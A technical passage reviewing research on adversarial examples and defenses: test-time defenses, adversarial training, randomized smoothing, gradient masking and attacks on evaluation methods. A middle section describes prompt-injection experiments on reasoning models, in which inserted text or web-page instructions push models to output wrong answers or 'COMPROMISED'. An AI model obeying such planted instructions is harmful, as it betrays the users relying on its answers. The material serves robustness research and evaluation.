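Elsayed and colleagues offered two explanations for why unhurried people resist adversarial examples. The brain has many feedback connections from later stages of processing to earlier ones, which the attacked networks lacked, and these may make people more robust. Or people may be just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that attacks on such networks don't find. Later work gives the second explanation some support. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that small perturbations made with ordinary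 networks hardly affect the category people see, while equally small ones made with adversarially trained networks strongly disrupt it and can steer people toward a chosen category. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) also reports that images from common attacks fool people.

But if most people see a new object after a long look, the original label may no longer be right. The 2024 study makes this point about its own images, whose official labels no longer match what people see.

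### Classifiers that adjust to each picture

Several groups have built classifiers that do extra computation on every input, running an optimization before they answer. It changes either the picture or the network's internal values, usually to improve a score that doesn't require knowing the right label. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested nine such defenses on CIFAR-10 with attacks adapted to each. The perturbation limit was 8/255, except for the defense that corrects internal values, where it was 2/255.

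| What the defense does with each picture | Running time, relative to the network alone | Robust accuracy, as first reported | Robust accuracy, re-measured | Robust accuracy of the network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves a differential equation in a late layer | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Raises the loss for all classes together | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Lowers a detector's estimate that the picture is adversarial | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
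| Adjusts the picture with a network trained to compare altered copies | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Raises confidence in the label already predicted | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Takes one gradient step guided by a second network | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Corrects the network's internal values (2/255) | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Makes outputs for two altered copies agree | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
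| Adds noise and cleans it with a generative model | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

None of the five defenses built on a robust network made it more robust. Four made it less robust, by 1.0 to 5.5 points. Most of these tests used 1,000 pictures, though, so a difference of one or two points is only 10 or 20 pictures. The other four defenses started from networks with little or no robustness, and three of them stayed below 13%.

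The clearest example of extra computation that reinforces a mistake is a defense that alters the picture to raise the network's confidence in the label it already predicted. If the network calls a panda a gibbon, the defense makes it surer of "gibbon", so the label can't change except through rounding errors. The reported gain came from hindering gradient attacks. When the scores are close to certain everywhere, the loss is nearly flat and its gradients give attackers little information. Under an attack by Croce's group that needs only the predicted label, the network's accuracy was 66.6% with or without the defense.

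Making two altered copies agree took 518 times the computation and added 3.7 points. The original test had used perturbations made for the network without the defense. Croce and colleagues instead ran the defense and averaged the gradients from each intermediate version of the picture, which pushed every stage of the adjustment toward a wrong label.

The generative model gave the largest gain, from 0.0% to 33.7%. It had learned separately to clean noisy pictures, so it contributed something the classifier didn't have. But 33.7% is still far below the 49.3% to 66.6% that the five robust networks in the table reached by themselves.

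### Reasoning about altered text

Many language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, and an operator can let them write more. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, using OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. In one task, the prompt contained an arithmetic problem and a marked passage that the model had to ignore. The attacker filled the passage with worked examples ending in wrong answers, to make the model give a wrong answer such as 42 or the right answer plus one. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but for an attack of any fixed length, the success rate fell toward zero as the model used more computation.

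The attack's success rate didn't always fall steadily. When the attacker wanted the model to output seven times the right answer, the attack at first became more successful as computation increased, probably because the model needed the extra computation to work out the attacker's pattern. In another task, the model answered a factual question using a web page into which the attacker had inserted instructions to output "COMPROMISED". More computation reduced the attack's success rate to zero in most settings.

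In these tasks the attacker could add text but not remove any. The problem, the instruction to ignore the passage and the facts on the web page all remained, so a model that worked through them again had the correct information. A stronger attacker who could optimize the numbers that represent the inserted text inside the model still did well when given enough numbers to adjust, although extra computation helped the model in nearly every task. Zaremba's group also found a prompt that made o1-mini in particular reason less, and so make more mistakes.

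In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), Wu, Xiang and colleagues repeated the test on open models whose reasoning length they could set. They cut the reasoning off at a chosen number of tokens (words or pieces of words), or added "Wait," to prolong it. QwQ-32B ignored unrelated instructions planted in its data about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000.

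The trend reversed when Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning instead of the final answer. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of cases in which the planted instruction didn't affect the reasoning fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning got longer. They attribute this to repeated chances, which also help an attacker who resubmits a picture to a random classifier. If each token has at least a 0.01% chance of being one the attacker wants, the chance that one appears is at least about 1% for 100 tokens and about 80% for 16,000. An operator who uses only the final answer can ignore these tokens, but they matter if the reasoning can trigger actions, such as a call to another program.

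Longer reasoning can also make a model overconfident. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) challenged the answers of nine leading reasoning models with repeated follow-up messages. Most held up much better than ordinary models, but misleading suggestions worked against all nine. A defense based on the model's confidence, which helps ordinary models, failed because long reasoning had inflated that confidence. Inserting random confidence values worked better.

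Robustness also depends on whether a model reasons in words or in internal vectors. Some newer models replace most of the written steps with about ten vectors, which saves computation. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) placed five tokens, chosen using gradients, in front of school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 40.7% to 25.3% for Llama-3.2 reasoning in words, and from 56.0% to 3.9% for CODI, a model built on Llama-3.2 that reasons in vectors. Part of this gap may come from the attack method, since gradients pass more easily through a few vectors than through a long written argument.

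### Reasoning about altered pictures

Extra reasoning has helped much less when the attack is in the pixels. Zaremba and colleagues tested an image-capable version of o1 on 200 photographs that other researchers had perturbed by up to 16/255 to fool Google's Bard chatbot. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model mislabeled 46% of them, and still mislabeled 39% at the highest level of computation shown.

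The likely cause is the problem with g and h. In typical systems, an image encoder converts the picture once, and a language model then reasons from the result. McDonald's group separated these steps by having one model describe an altered photograph of an American coot, a black water bird, and another, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, choose a label from the description alone. LLaVA, a model without adversarial training, described "a colorful abstract representation of a person swimming", and Claude answered "seashore" at both low and high reasoning effort. When an adversarially trained relative of LLaVA described a black bird, possibly a duck, Claude chose the wrong bird at low effort and the coot at high effort.

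They then measured the accuracy of five models on the same 200 photographs, with and without written reasoning. FARE is a version of LLaVA with moderate adversarial training, and Delta2 is a version with extensive adversarial training. The two large models had to choose among 1,000 labels instead of 30, so their scores can't be compared with the others'.

| Model | Unaltered, direct answer | Unaltered, with reasoning | Altered, direct answer | Altered, with reasoning |
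|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2 | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

McDonald and colleagues conclude that reasoning adds robustness only to models that already have some, but their table supports a weaker claim. On altered pictures, reasoning gained LLaVA 6.5 points and FARE 9.5, a difference of six pictures out of 200. They counted only FARE's gain as real because LLaVA's missed a strict threshold for statistical significance. The clearest evidence is that reasoning helped the adversarially trained models as much on altered pictures as on unaltered ones, while the other three gained about half as much on altered pictures as on unaltered ones, or less.

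Another of their experiments separates the effect of time from the effect of information. The attacker changed pictures by up to 64/255 to make a model name a wrong shape, color or texture. Some prompts also stated the right answer and told the model to trust it over the image. Against Delta2, PGD needed 25 steps on average without this sentence, 51 with it, and 63 when the prompt repeated it five times. Stating the answer once therefore added 26 steps, while repeating it added only 12 more. Against LLaVA, PGD needed six or seven steps with all three prompts.

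In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) found that long reasoning helps with hard logical questions but can lead a model to disregard the image and fail on basic visual ones. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) also describes models drifting away from the image and toward text.

Chen and colleagues tested images as well as text, attacking the images with PGD at 4/255. On one set of visual questions, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL, which reasons in words, fell from 72.7% to 10.9%. Three models built on it that reason in vectors fell from about 70% to between 1.8% and 3.8%. Accuracy hardly changed when they replaced those vectors with zeros, so the extra computation had contributed almost nothing to the answers.

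## Methods that do make the errors rarer

Adversarial training and randomized smoothing keep much of their effectiveness against attackers who know about them. The first trains a network on adversarially altered images. The second takes a vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of an image, which allows a mathematical guarantee of robustness. Both methods reduce accuracy on unaltered images and require more computation, but operators can recover some of the accuracy by combining a robust network with an ordinary one.

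### Training on altered pictures

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each picture that the budget allows:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\left(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\right)$$

Here f_θ is the network with weights θ, x_i is a training image, y_i is its correct label and δ_i is the perturbation. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization.

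Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so trainers approximate it with PGD. For each batch of pictures, they run a few PGD steps against the network's current weights and compute the loss on the altered pictures with the correct labels. Then they move the weights a small step to lower that loss. Every batch needs fresh perturbations, because those made for the old weights may not be the worst ones for the new weights.

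Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 usually takes ten PGD steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the computation for each training step at nine times that of an ordinary one. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a range of 3 to 30 times for the whole training run.

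Many people train with a variant called TRADES. Its loss is the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture plus β times a penalty for how far an attack can move the scores. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied β on CIFAR-10. Raising it from 2 to 3 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 94.35% and raised robust accuracy only from 71.22% to 71.31%. Raising it further, to 6, lowered both.

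Adversarially trained networks also overfit in that their robustness on test pictures can fall while the training loss keeps falling and clean accuracy stays stable, as Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) describe in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. The most effective remedy so far is to train on more pictures, generated with a diffusion model. Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer on the CIFAR-10 training set alone and got 56.85% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, with 77.16% clean accuracy. When nine tenths of the training pictures were synthetic, the figures rose to 73.77% and 94.40%. The gain is probably larger for transformers than for convolutional networks, since transformers need more data. In the standard recipe the diffusion model learns from the same real pictures as the classifier, so the benefit comes from how it interpolates between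 them.

Besides using the diffusion model to generate extra pictures, Huang and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pulls the classifier's internal numbers toward those the diffusion model computes for the same picture. This improved clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes instead of ten) and ImageNet. A simple classifier built on the diffusion model's internal numbers resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network, but it could not compete with adversarial training against larger ones.

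### Current scores and their cost

RobustBench leaves out defenses that make random choices or run an optimization for each picture, so its leading entries all rely on adversarial training. In July 2026, Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 robust models on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 entry reached 75.28%. It is the network with 73.71% robust accuracy by Bartoldson's group plus a modification called MeanSparse, which Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) add after training. (The June 2026 ranking that put the 73.71% network first evidently left out the modified version.)

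Just before each activation function, MeanSparse replaces any value close to its channel's training-set average with that average. Small changes near the average then have no effect on later layers. The step also passes no gradient back for the values it replaces. A defense can score well by hindering gradient attacks, so the extra 1.57 points should be treated with caution. AutoAttack includes one attack that uses no gradients, which partly addresses this concern. A more direct check would be to compute the gradients as if the step were absent.

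Two strong results come from models outside Bunzel's tables. The largest transformer that Wu, Song and colleagues trained reached 74.97% on CIFAR-10, with better clean accuracy than any entry in those tables. On ImageNet, Wang, Li and colleagues trained a network with a billion weights on more than a billion web images and reached 71.0% at a budget of 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record. Their released scores give its clean accuracy as 83.9%.

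| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Convolutional network with MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Vision transformer, synthetic pictures | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Convolutional network with MeanSparse | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Vision transformer, synthetic pictures | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Transformer with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% |
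| ImageNet, 4/255 | Vision transformer, a billion web images | 83.9% | 71.0% |

To reduce the computation needed at that scale, Wang, Li and colleagues trained mostly on shrunken pictures with weak attacks, then finished with a short stage of larger pictures and stronger attacks. In a test on a smaller transformer, halving the pictures' width and height in the long stage cut the computation by three quarters and lowered accuracy under PGD from 54.5% to 52.5%. The largest network also kept 70.4% accuracy against ℓ2 perturbations of length 2, though they trained it only against ℓ∞ perturbations.

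Bunzel estimated how much clean accuracy robust models lose by comparing each with an ordinary model of the same or a closely related design. The average gap was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. The average gap is larger when robust models are compared with the best ordinary classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the most robust entry misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered pictures, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary classifier.

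Whether this is a good trade depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an attacker alters a share q of the pictures, always within the budget, and every mistake costs the same. The ordinary classifier then errs on 0.5% of the unaltered pictures and essentially all of the altered ones, while the robust classifier errs on 6.4% and 24.7%. The robust classifier makes fewer mistakes in total only when

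$$75.3\,q > 5.9\,(1-q), \qquad\text{or}\qquad q > 7.3\%.$$

An operator who expects fewer attacks can still prefer the robust classifier if mistakes under attack do more harm than other mistakes. But for a photo album that nobody attacks, adversarial training mostly adds errors.

### How far scaling can go

The steady gains from bigger models and more data raise the possibility that scale alone will finish the job. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how far it could go on CIFAR-10. They trained eight sizes of convolutional network, from 6 to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality. For synthetic pictures of perfect quality, their formula for the loss is

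$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E.$$

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants fitted to the training runs. Increasing N and D shrinks the first two terms but not E. When the group converted the loss into accuracy, robust accuracy leveled off near 90%. Reaching the level they measured for people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest GPUs of the time. Their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations.

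Three members of the group and GPT-4 labeled the 2,629 altered test pictures that had fooled the best network. The group counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labeled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. The remaining 727 pictures were invalid, meaning the attack had changed or hidden what they showed. For 39% of these, most people chose the same wrong label as the network. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

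If people would have labeled the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set is 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the human figure comes from three researchers looking at pictures built to fool a network, and the ceiling comes from extending a fitted curve across about nine orders of magnitude. Both figures still suggest that 100% is the wrong target at 8/255, because a classifier that agreed with people on every picture would be marked wrong on some of them.

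Progress on CIFAR-10 was slow in the two years after this estimate, as it had forecast. MeanSparse added 1.57 points of robust accuracy, and the transformer by Wu, Song and colleagues added 1.26, along with about two points of clean accuracy. But the forecast assumes one family of networks and one way of training, and a method that needs less computation could make the 10³⁰ figure irrelevant. Scaling up helped far more on ImageNet, where the allowed perturbation is half as large and earlier training had used much smaller models and datasets.

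### A vote with a guarantee

Every robust accuracy so far is only an upper bound. Randomized smoothing gives a lower bound. The operator adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs a base classifier f on each copy, and outputs the most common label. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) define the resulting classifier g as

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ P\left(f(x+\eta)=c\right), \qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

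where η is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. Suppose f gives the winning label to a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. They proved that g then gives the same label to every picture within ℓ2 distance

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

of x, whatever kind of function f is. (If the runner-up's share p_B is known to be below 1 − p, the radius is larger, σ/2 times the difference between Φ⁻¹(p) and Φ⁻¹(p_B).)

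The proof looks for the worst possible f. An attacker who adds δ to the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, but cannot change f. All we know about f is that it gives the winning label to a share p of the original cloud, so the most damaging f would put its mistakes where the moved cloud is dense and the original cloud is thin. The ratio of the two densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst f therefore makes all its mistakes beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original picture. After the move, the center of the cloud is closer to this boundary by the length of δ, and the share of copies with the winning label is

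$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than R. The radius R matches the earlier formula for the distance to the nearest error in noise, which held only if the boundary was flat. Here a flat boundary is the worst case, so the result holds for a boundary of any shape.

If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the normal quantile is 1.28, so the radius is 0.64. The winning share stays at or above 75% under a perturbation of length 0.3, and above 50% under one just shorter than 0.64.

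The ℓ2 radius allows large changes to a few pixel values but only tiny changes to all of them. A perturbation that changes each of the 3,072 values by e has length e√3072, or about 55e, so e can be at most 0.0116, or about 3/255, to stay within a radius of 0.64. Covering the usual budget of 8/255 would take a radius of 1.74, which requires 99.97% of the noisy copies to agree when σ = 0.5. With σ = 1, only 96% would have to agree, but classifying pictures with twice as much noise is much harder.

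### Why other random alterations give no guarantee

The guarantee depends on the overlap between the two clouds. Any noisy picture that could arise from the altered panda could also arise from the original, with a similar probability if δ is short compared with σ. Random cropping doesn't ensure such overlap. A 32 by 32 picture has 81 possible crops of 24 by 24 pixels, and if the attacker has changed every pixel, no crop of the altered picture equals any crop of the original. A classifier could label all the original crops "panda" and all the altered ones "gibbon", so a unanimous vote on the original doesn't guarantee anything about the altered picture.

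The overlap also explains why training on noise helps here, while training on crops or rotations can make a defense that relies on them useless. A network that labels noisy copies of photographs correctly has in effect learned to label most noisy copies of slightly altered photographs. The theorem holds even if f was not trained on noise, but then it is of little use. Noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 28 in 3,072 dimensions, more than 40 times the radius of 0.64. An ordinary network was not trained on such noisy pictures and would mislabel many of them, so the vote would have a small margin or settle on a wrong label. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base classifier on pictures with the same amount of noise.

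The theorem also holds when f makes random choices of its own, so it covers some purifiers. DiffPure adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.16, and f can be its cleaning step followed by the classifier. If 90% of the purified copies agree, the majority vote is safe within a radius of 0.16 × 1.28 ≈ 0.2. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a change of that size alters each pixel value by less than 1/255. The successful attacks on DiffPure can change each value by up to 8/255, about nine times as much, so they don't conflict with the guarantee.

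### What the guarantee costs

Nobody can compute the share p exactly for a neural network, so the operator has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a value that p exceeds with 99.9% confidence. If that value is not above one half, the system gives no label. The number of copies limits the radius even when all of them agree. With 100 copies, the most one can conclude is p > 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75 when σ = 0.5. With 100,000, the radius is about 1.9.

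Certifying a CIFAR-10 picture took 15 seconds on one graphics card of the time, and certifying an ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. Labeling an ImageNet picture without giving a radius took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the system then gave no label for 12% of ordinary pictures, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies.

Cohen and colleagues report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that are labeled correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. The last column below shows how much all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture can change at once within each ℓ2 radius.

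| ℓ2 radius | Noise σ | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified accuracy | Equivalent ℓ∞ change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0.3/255 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% | 0.7/255 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% | 1.3/255 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% | 2.0/255 |

The figures for adversarial training are much higher, up to 71.0% at 4/255, but future attacks could lower them. No future attack can push the smoothed classifier below 49% at the smallest radius, apart from the 0.1% chance of error in each certificate. Later certified defenses improved on these 2019 results, but Huang and colleagues note that they often make classification much slower or resist actual attacks less well than adversarially trained networks do.

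An attacker can also use a perturbation slightly shorter than R to push the vote close to a tie, which will often make the system return no answer. Lucas and colleagues fixed the noise, which stops an attacker from gaining by resubmitting such pictures. But the theorem covers the vote over all possible noise, and an attacker who knows a small fixed set of noise patterns could target that set.

### Mixing a robust network with an accurate one

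Robust networks make more mistakes on ordinary pictures and ordinary networks fail under attack, so an operator might combine the two. Averaging their scores equally gives little protection. Salvatore and colleagues note that robust CIFAR-10 networks typically assign the right class a probability of 60% to 70% on pictures they label correctly, while ordinary networks often assign it 95% or more. The ordinary network's scores therefore determine most of the combined answers, including the wrong ones an attacker causes.

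Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, mix the scores with unequal weights. (Despite the name, the method is separate from randomized smoothing.) Let w be the weight on the robust network, and suppose an attacker has full control of the ordinary one and makes it give a score of 1 to a wrong class k. The mix still gives the right class y if

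$$w\,(h_y - h_k) > 1-w, \qquad\text{or}\qquad h_y-h_k > \frac{1-w}{w},$$

where h_y and h_k are the robust network's scores for the two classes. With equal weights the right-hand side is 1, which no margin can exceed. With w = 0.75 it is one third, so a robust network that gives 0.6 to "panda" and 0.2 to "gibbon" can outvote a completely fooled partner.

On unaltered pictures, if the ordinary network is right and sure, it can correct the robust network's mistake as long as the robust network prefers the wrong class by less than the same threshold of one third. The mix therefore works only if the robust network has large margins when it is right under attack and small ones when it is wrong on unaltered pictures. Bai and colleagues identify this difference in confidence as the key to their result.

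On CIFAR-100 their mix reached 85.21% clean accuracy and 38.72% robust accuracy at 8/255. When they submitted it to RobustBench, it was the second most robust CIFAR-100 entry, with clean accuracy ten points higher than any other listed model. They also adapted a detector of altered pictures to set w separately for each picture. The detector gives the attacker another component to fool, so they tested the system with an adaptive attack as well as AutoAttack.

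The mix mainly improves clean accuracy. If an attack fools the robust network, the attacker can usually fool the ordinary one with the same perturbation, leaving the mix with no source of the right answer. The mix also misclassifies some pictures that the robust network labels correctly by a thin margin. Its robust accuracy therefore depends on the robust network. That accuracy is 38.72%, so more than three in five pictures still have an error within the budget.

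Better adversarial training has since narrowed the mix's advantage. The transformer by Wu, Song and colleagues, a single network, has 2.8 points less clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 than the mix but 5.4 points more robust accuracy. Mixing can still improve such a network, since it works with any robust classifier. MixedNUTS, a later version of the method by Bai's group, has 95.23% clean accuracy, the highest of the 98 CIFAR-10 entries that Bunzel compared.

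## How robustness tests miss the errors that remain

Except for the certified figures, every robust accuracy given above for a defense depends on the attack used to measure it. An attack can fail because no perturbation within the budget causes an error, or because the search misses one that does. Testers count both as correct answers, so a weak attack can make a fragile network look as good as a robust one.

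### Gradients that don't lead to errors

PGD finds only the errors it can reach by following the gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) studies defenses with gradient masking, meaning they have no useful gradients for making adversarial examples, whether or not such examples exist.

A small change to an ordinary network shows the difference between masking and robustness. A network's last step turns one raw score per class into positive scores that sum to 1. Suppose we multiply every raw score by 20 before that step. The order of the classes stays the same, so the network gives every picture the same label as before and keeps all its errors. But if the right class used to lead by 10, it now leads by 200, and the final scores of the wrong classes fall to about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. The gradient of the usual loss shrinks with those scores.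 Standard 32-bit arithmetic can't store a positive number much below 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer records a gradient of zero and PGD never moves from its starting point.

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three ways in which the design of a defense can cause masking. Shattered gradients come from steps that have no usable derivative, such as rounding, or from numerical errors. The attacker's remedy is BPDA, which ignores such a step when computing the gradient. If g is the step, f the network and x̂ the current picture, the attacker uses

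$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)},$$

which is the gradient of the network alone, computed at the processed picture. The errors in this approximation mostly average out over many steps.

Stochastic gradients come from random choices, and attackers deal with them by averaging over many draws (EOT).

Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defense runs a network many times in a row, as some purifiers do, because the gradient is then a product of many factors. If each of 1,000 steps shrinks it by 10%, it ends up at 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶ of its original size, which is too small to store. An attacker can avoid differentiating through the defense g by searching only among images that g leaves unchanged. This requires a differentiable function h with g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The attacker can then adjust z and compute gradients through h instead of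 g.

The group examined all nine uncertified defenses at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed to withstand attackers who know the network's weights. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the group's attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. The other two were forms of adversarial training.

### Warning signs

Gradient masking can often be detected because it stops attacks from behaving as they should. When an attack works properly, many small steps should do at least as well as one large step, and an attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't. Allowing more perturbation should raise the success rate, and an attack with no limit on perturbation should always succeed. Trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget should not find errors that a gradient attack missed. Athalye and colleagues recommend treating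 a violation of any of these expectations as evidence that the attack is failing.

Many researchers then began to treat the absence of the listed signs as proof that a defense did not mask gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the signs don't describe every kind of masking, so their absence doesn't rule it out. Athalye's group had said the same when they published the list.

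### An ensemble of almost everything

One defense combined most of the checks described so far. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) first made four copies of each picture, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. They enlarged the copies to the same size and gave each one random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes in contrast and color. A single network, ResNet152, received all four copies at once.

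They then fitted a simple classifier to each of the network's intermediate layers, so that one network supplied dozens of predictions, and combined these with a voting method called CrossMax. In the strongest version, they trained three such networks and used CrossMax again to combine their results. They reported robust accuracies of 71.88% on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, without adversarial training. The best CIFAR-100 result on RobustBench at the time was 42.67%.

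The evaluation used the version of AutoAttack designed for randomized defenses, on 128 images for CIFAR-10 and 512 for CIFAR-100. With 128 images, chance alone allows an error of about eight points either way. The results also include lower accuracies for separate stages of the attack, such as 37.32% instead of 48.16% on CIFAR-100. The higher figure apparently comes from classifying the finished images once more with fresh random choices, so that some images the defense had already misclassified could be counted as correct.

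The two researchers thought gradient masking was very unlikely, and they had other evidence for the defense. Images altered to fool the last layer of a network hardly affected the predictions from its early and middle layers. But this only tests whether an attack on one member of an ensemble transfers to the others, and an attacker can still target all the members together when transfer is low.

They also found that attacks on their model produced recognizable features of the target class instead of noise, and they expect models with this property to be robust. But the property can come from the way the attacker builds the perturbation. They built perturbations as sums of patterns at several resolutions and used them to generate recognizable pictures from ordinary pretrained classifiers and CLIP models, which had no special protection. Recognizable attacks also show only what an attacker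 finds by following the gradient, so they can't rule out the errors that gradient masking hides.

### How the vote hides errors

CrossMax is worth working through, because its formula shows why a gradient attack struggles and also how to get around it. Let z_ic be the raw score that member i gives class c. First, subtract from each member's scores that member's own highest score:

$$a_{ic} = z_{ic} - \max_k z_{ik}.$$

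Each member's favorite class now has 0 and its other classes have negative numbers. Then, for each class, subtract the highest value that any member gives it and take the median over the members:

$$s_c = \operatorname{median}_i(a_{ic}) - \max_i(a_{ic}).$$

The prediction is the class with the highest s. A class has a high s if its median score across members is close to its highest score, so one badly fooled member can't decide the result. For the layers of a single network, the third-highest value replaces the median.

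The score of each class depends on only two members, those with the median and maximum values, so the gradient carries no information about the others. If five members have the values 0, −1, −2, −4 and −6 for "gibbon", the score is −2. Raising the fourth from −4 to −2.1 would bring the attacker closer to success without changing the score. When a step does move the median, another member may become the median and the gradient changes direction. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this, and compare it to a game of cat and mouse.

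The same formula lets an attacker get around the vote. If a perturbation makes every member rate "gibbon" highest, then for that class a is 0 for every member and s is 0. No class can score higher, since a median can't exceed a maximum, so "gibbon" wins. An attacker can therefore ignore the vote's gradient, add up the members' losses as for any other ensemble, and push all the members toward one class. CrossMax may make the attacker fool more members than a plain average would, but it can't help on pictures where all the members share an error.

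In their own test at 8/255, Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined the same ten ordinary networks in two ways. Averaging the networks' scores gave almost no robust accuracy, while CrossMax gave 17 times as much.

### The attack, its bug and the reply

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, attributed the defense's high scores to severe gradient masking caused by its vote and its randomness. Their unit test of the attack changed the task so that an adversarial example was certain to exist within the budget, then recorded whether the attack found one. The attack passed on only 60% of the samples, although an adequate attack should pass on nearly all of them. A robustness test using this attack would have counted the remaining pictures as safe despite a known error nearby.

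They then attacked the defense with standard adaptive methods and published two sets of results, the second after correcting a mistake in their code.

| Data, budget 8/255 | AutoAttack | Adaptive attack, first version | Adaptive attack, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61.8% | 3.5% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.9% | 0.3% | 13.6% |

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, explains the mistake. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and limited the changes in each round to 8/255, but it measured them from the previous round's result instead of the original picture. The total change was therefore close to 16/255 after two rounds and 24/255 after three, and it could reach 160/255. Changes that large can erase a picture's content, so the figures of 3.5% and 0.3% are not evidence about robustness at 8/255. Zhang's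 group acknowledged the error when Fort pointed it out in December 2024 and corrected the paper in February 2025.

The correction weakens the attack's result but doesn't change the main conclusion. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive attack still removed about 51 of the 61.8 points that the defense had scored under AutoAttack. The remaining points may reflect real robustness, since an ordinary network scores zero at this perturbation budget, or a later attack may remove them. On both datasets, the best adversarially trained networks score more than three times as high as the defense does under the adaptive attack.

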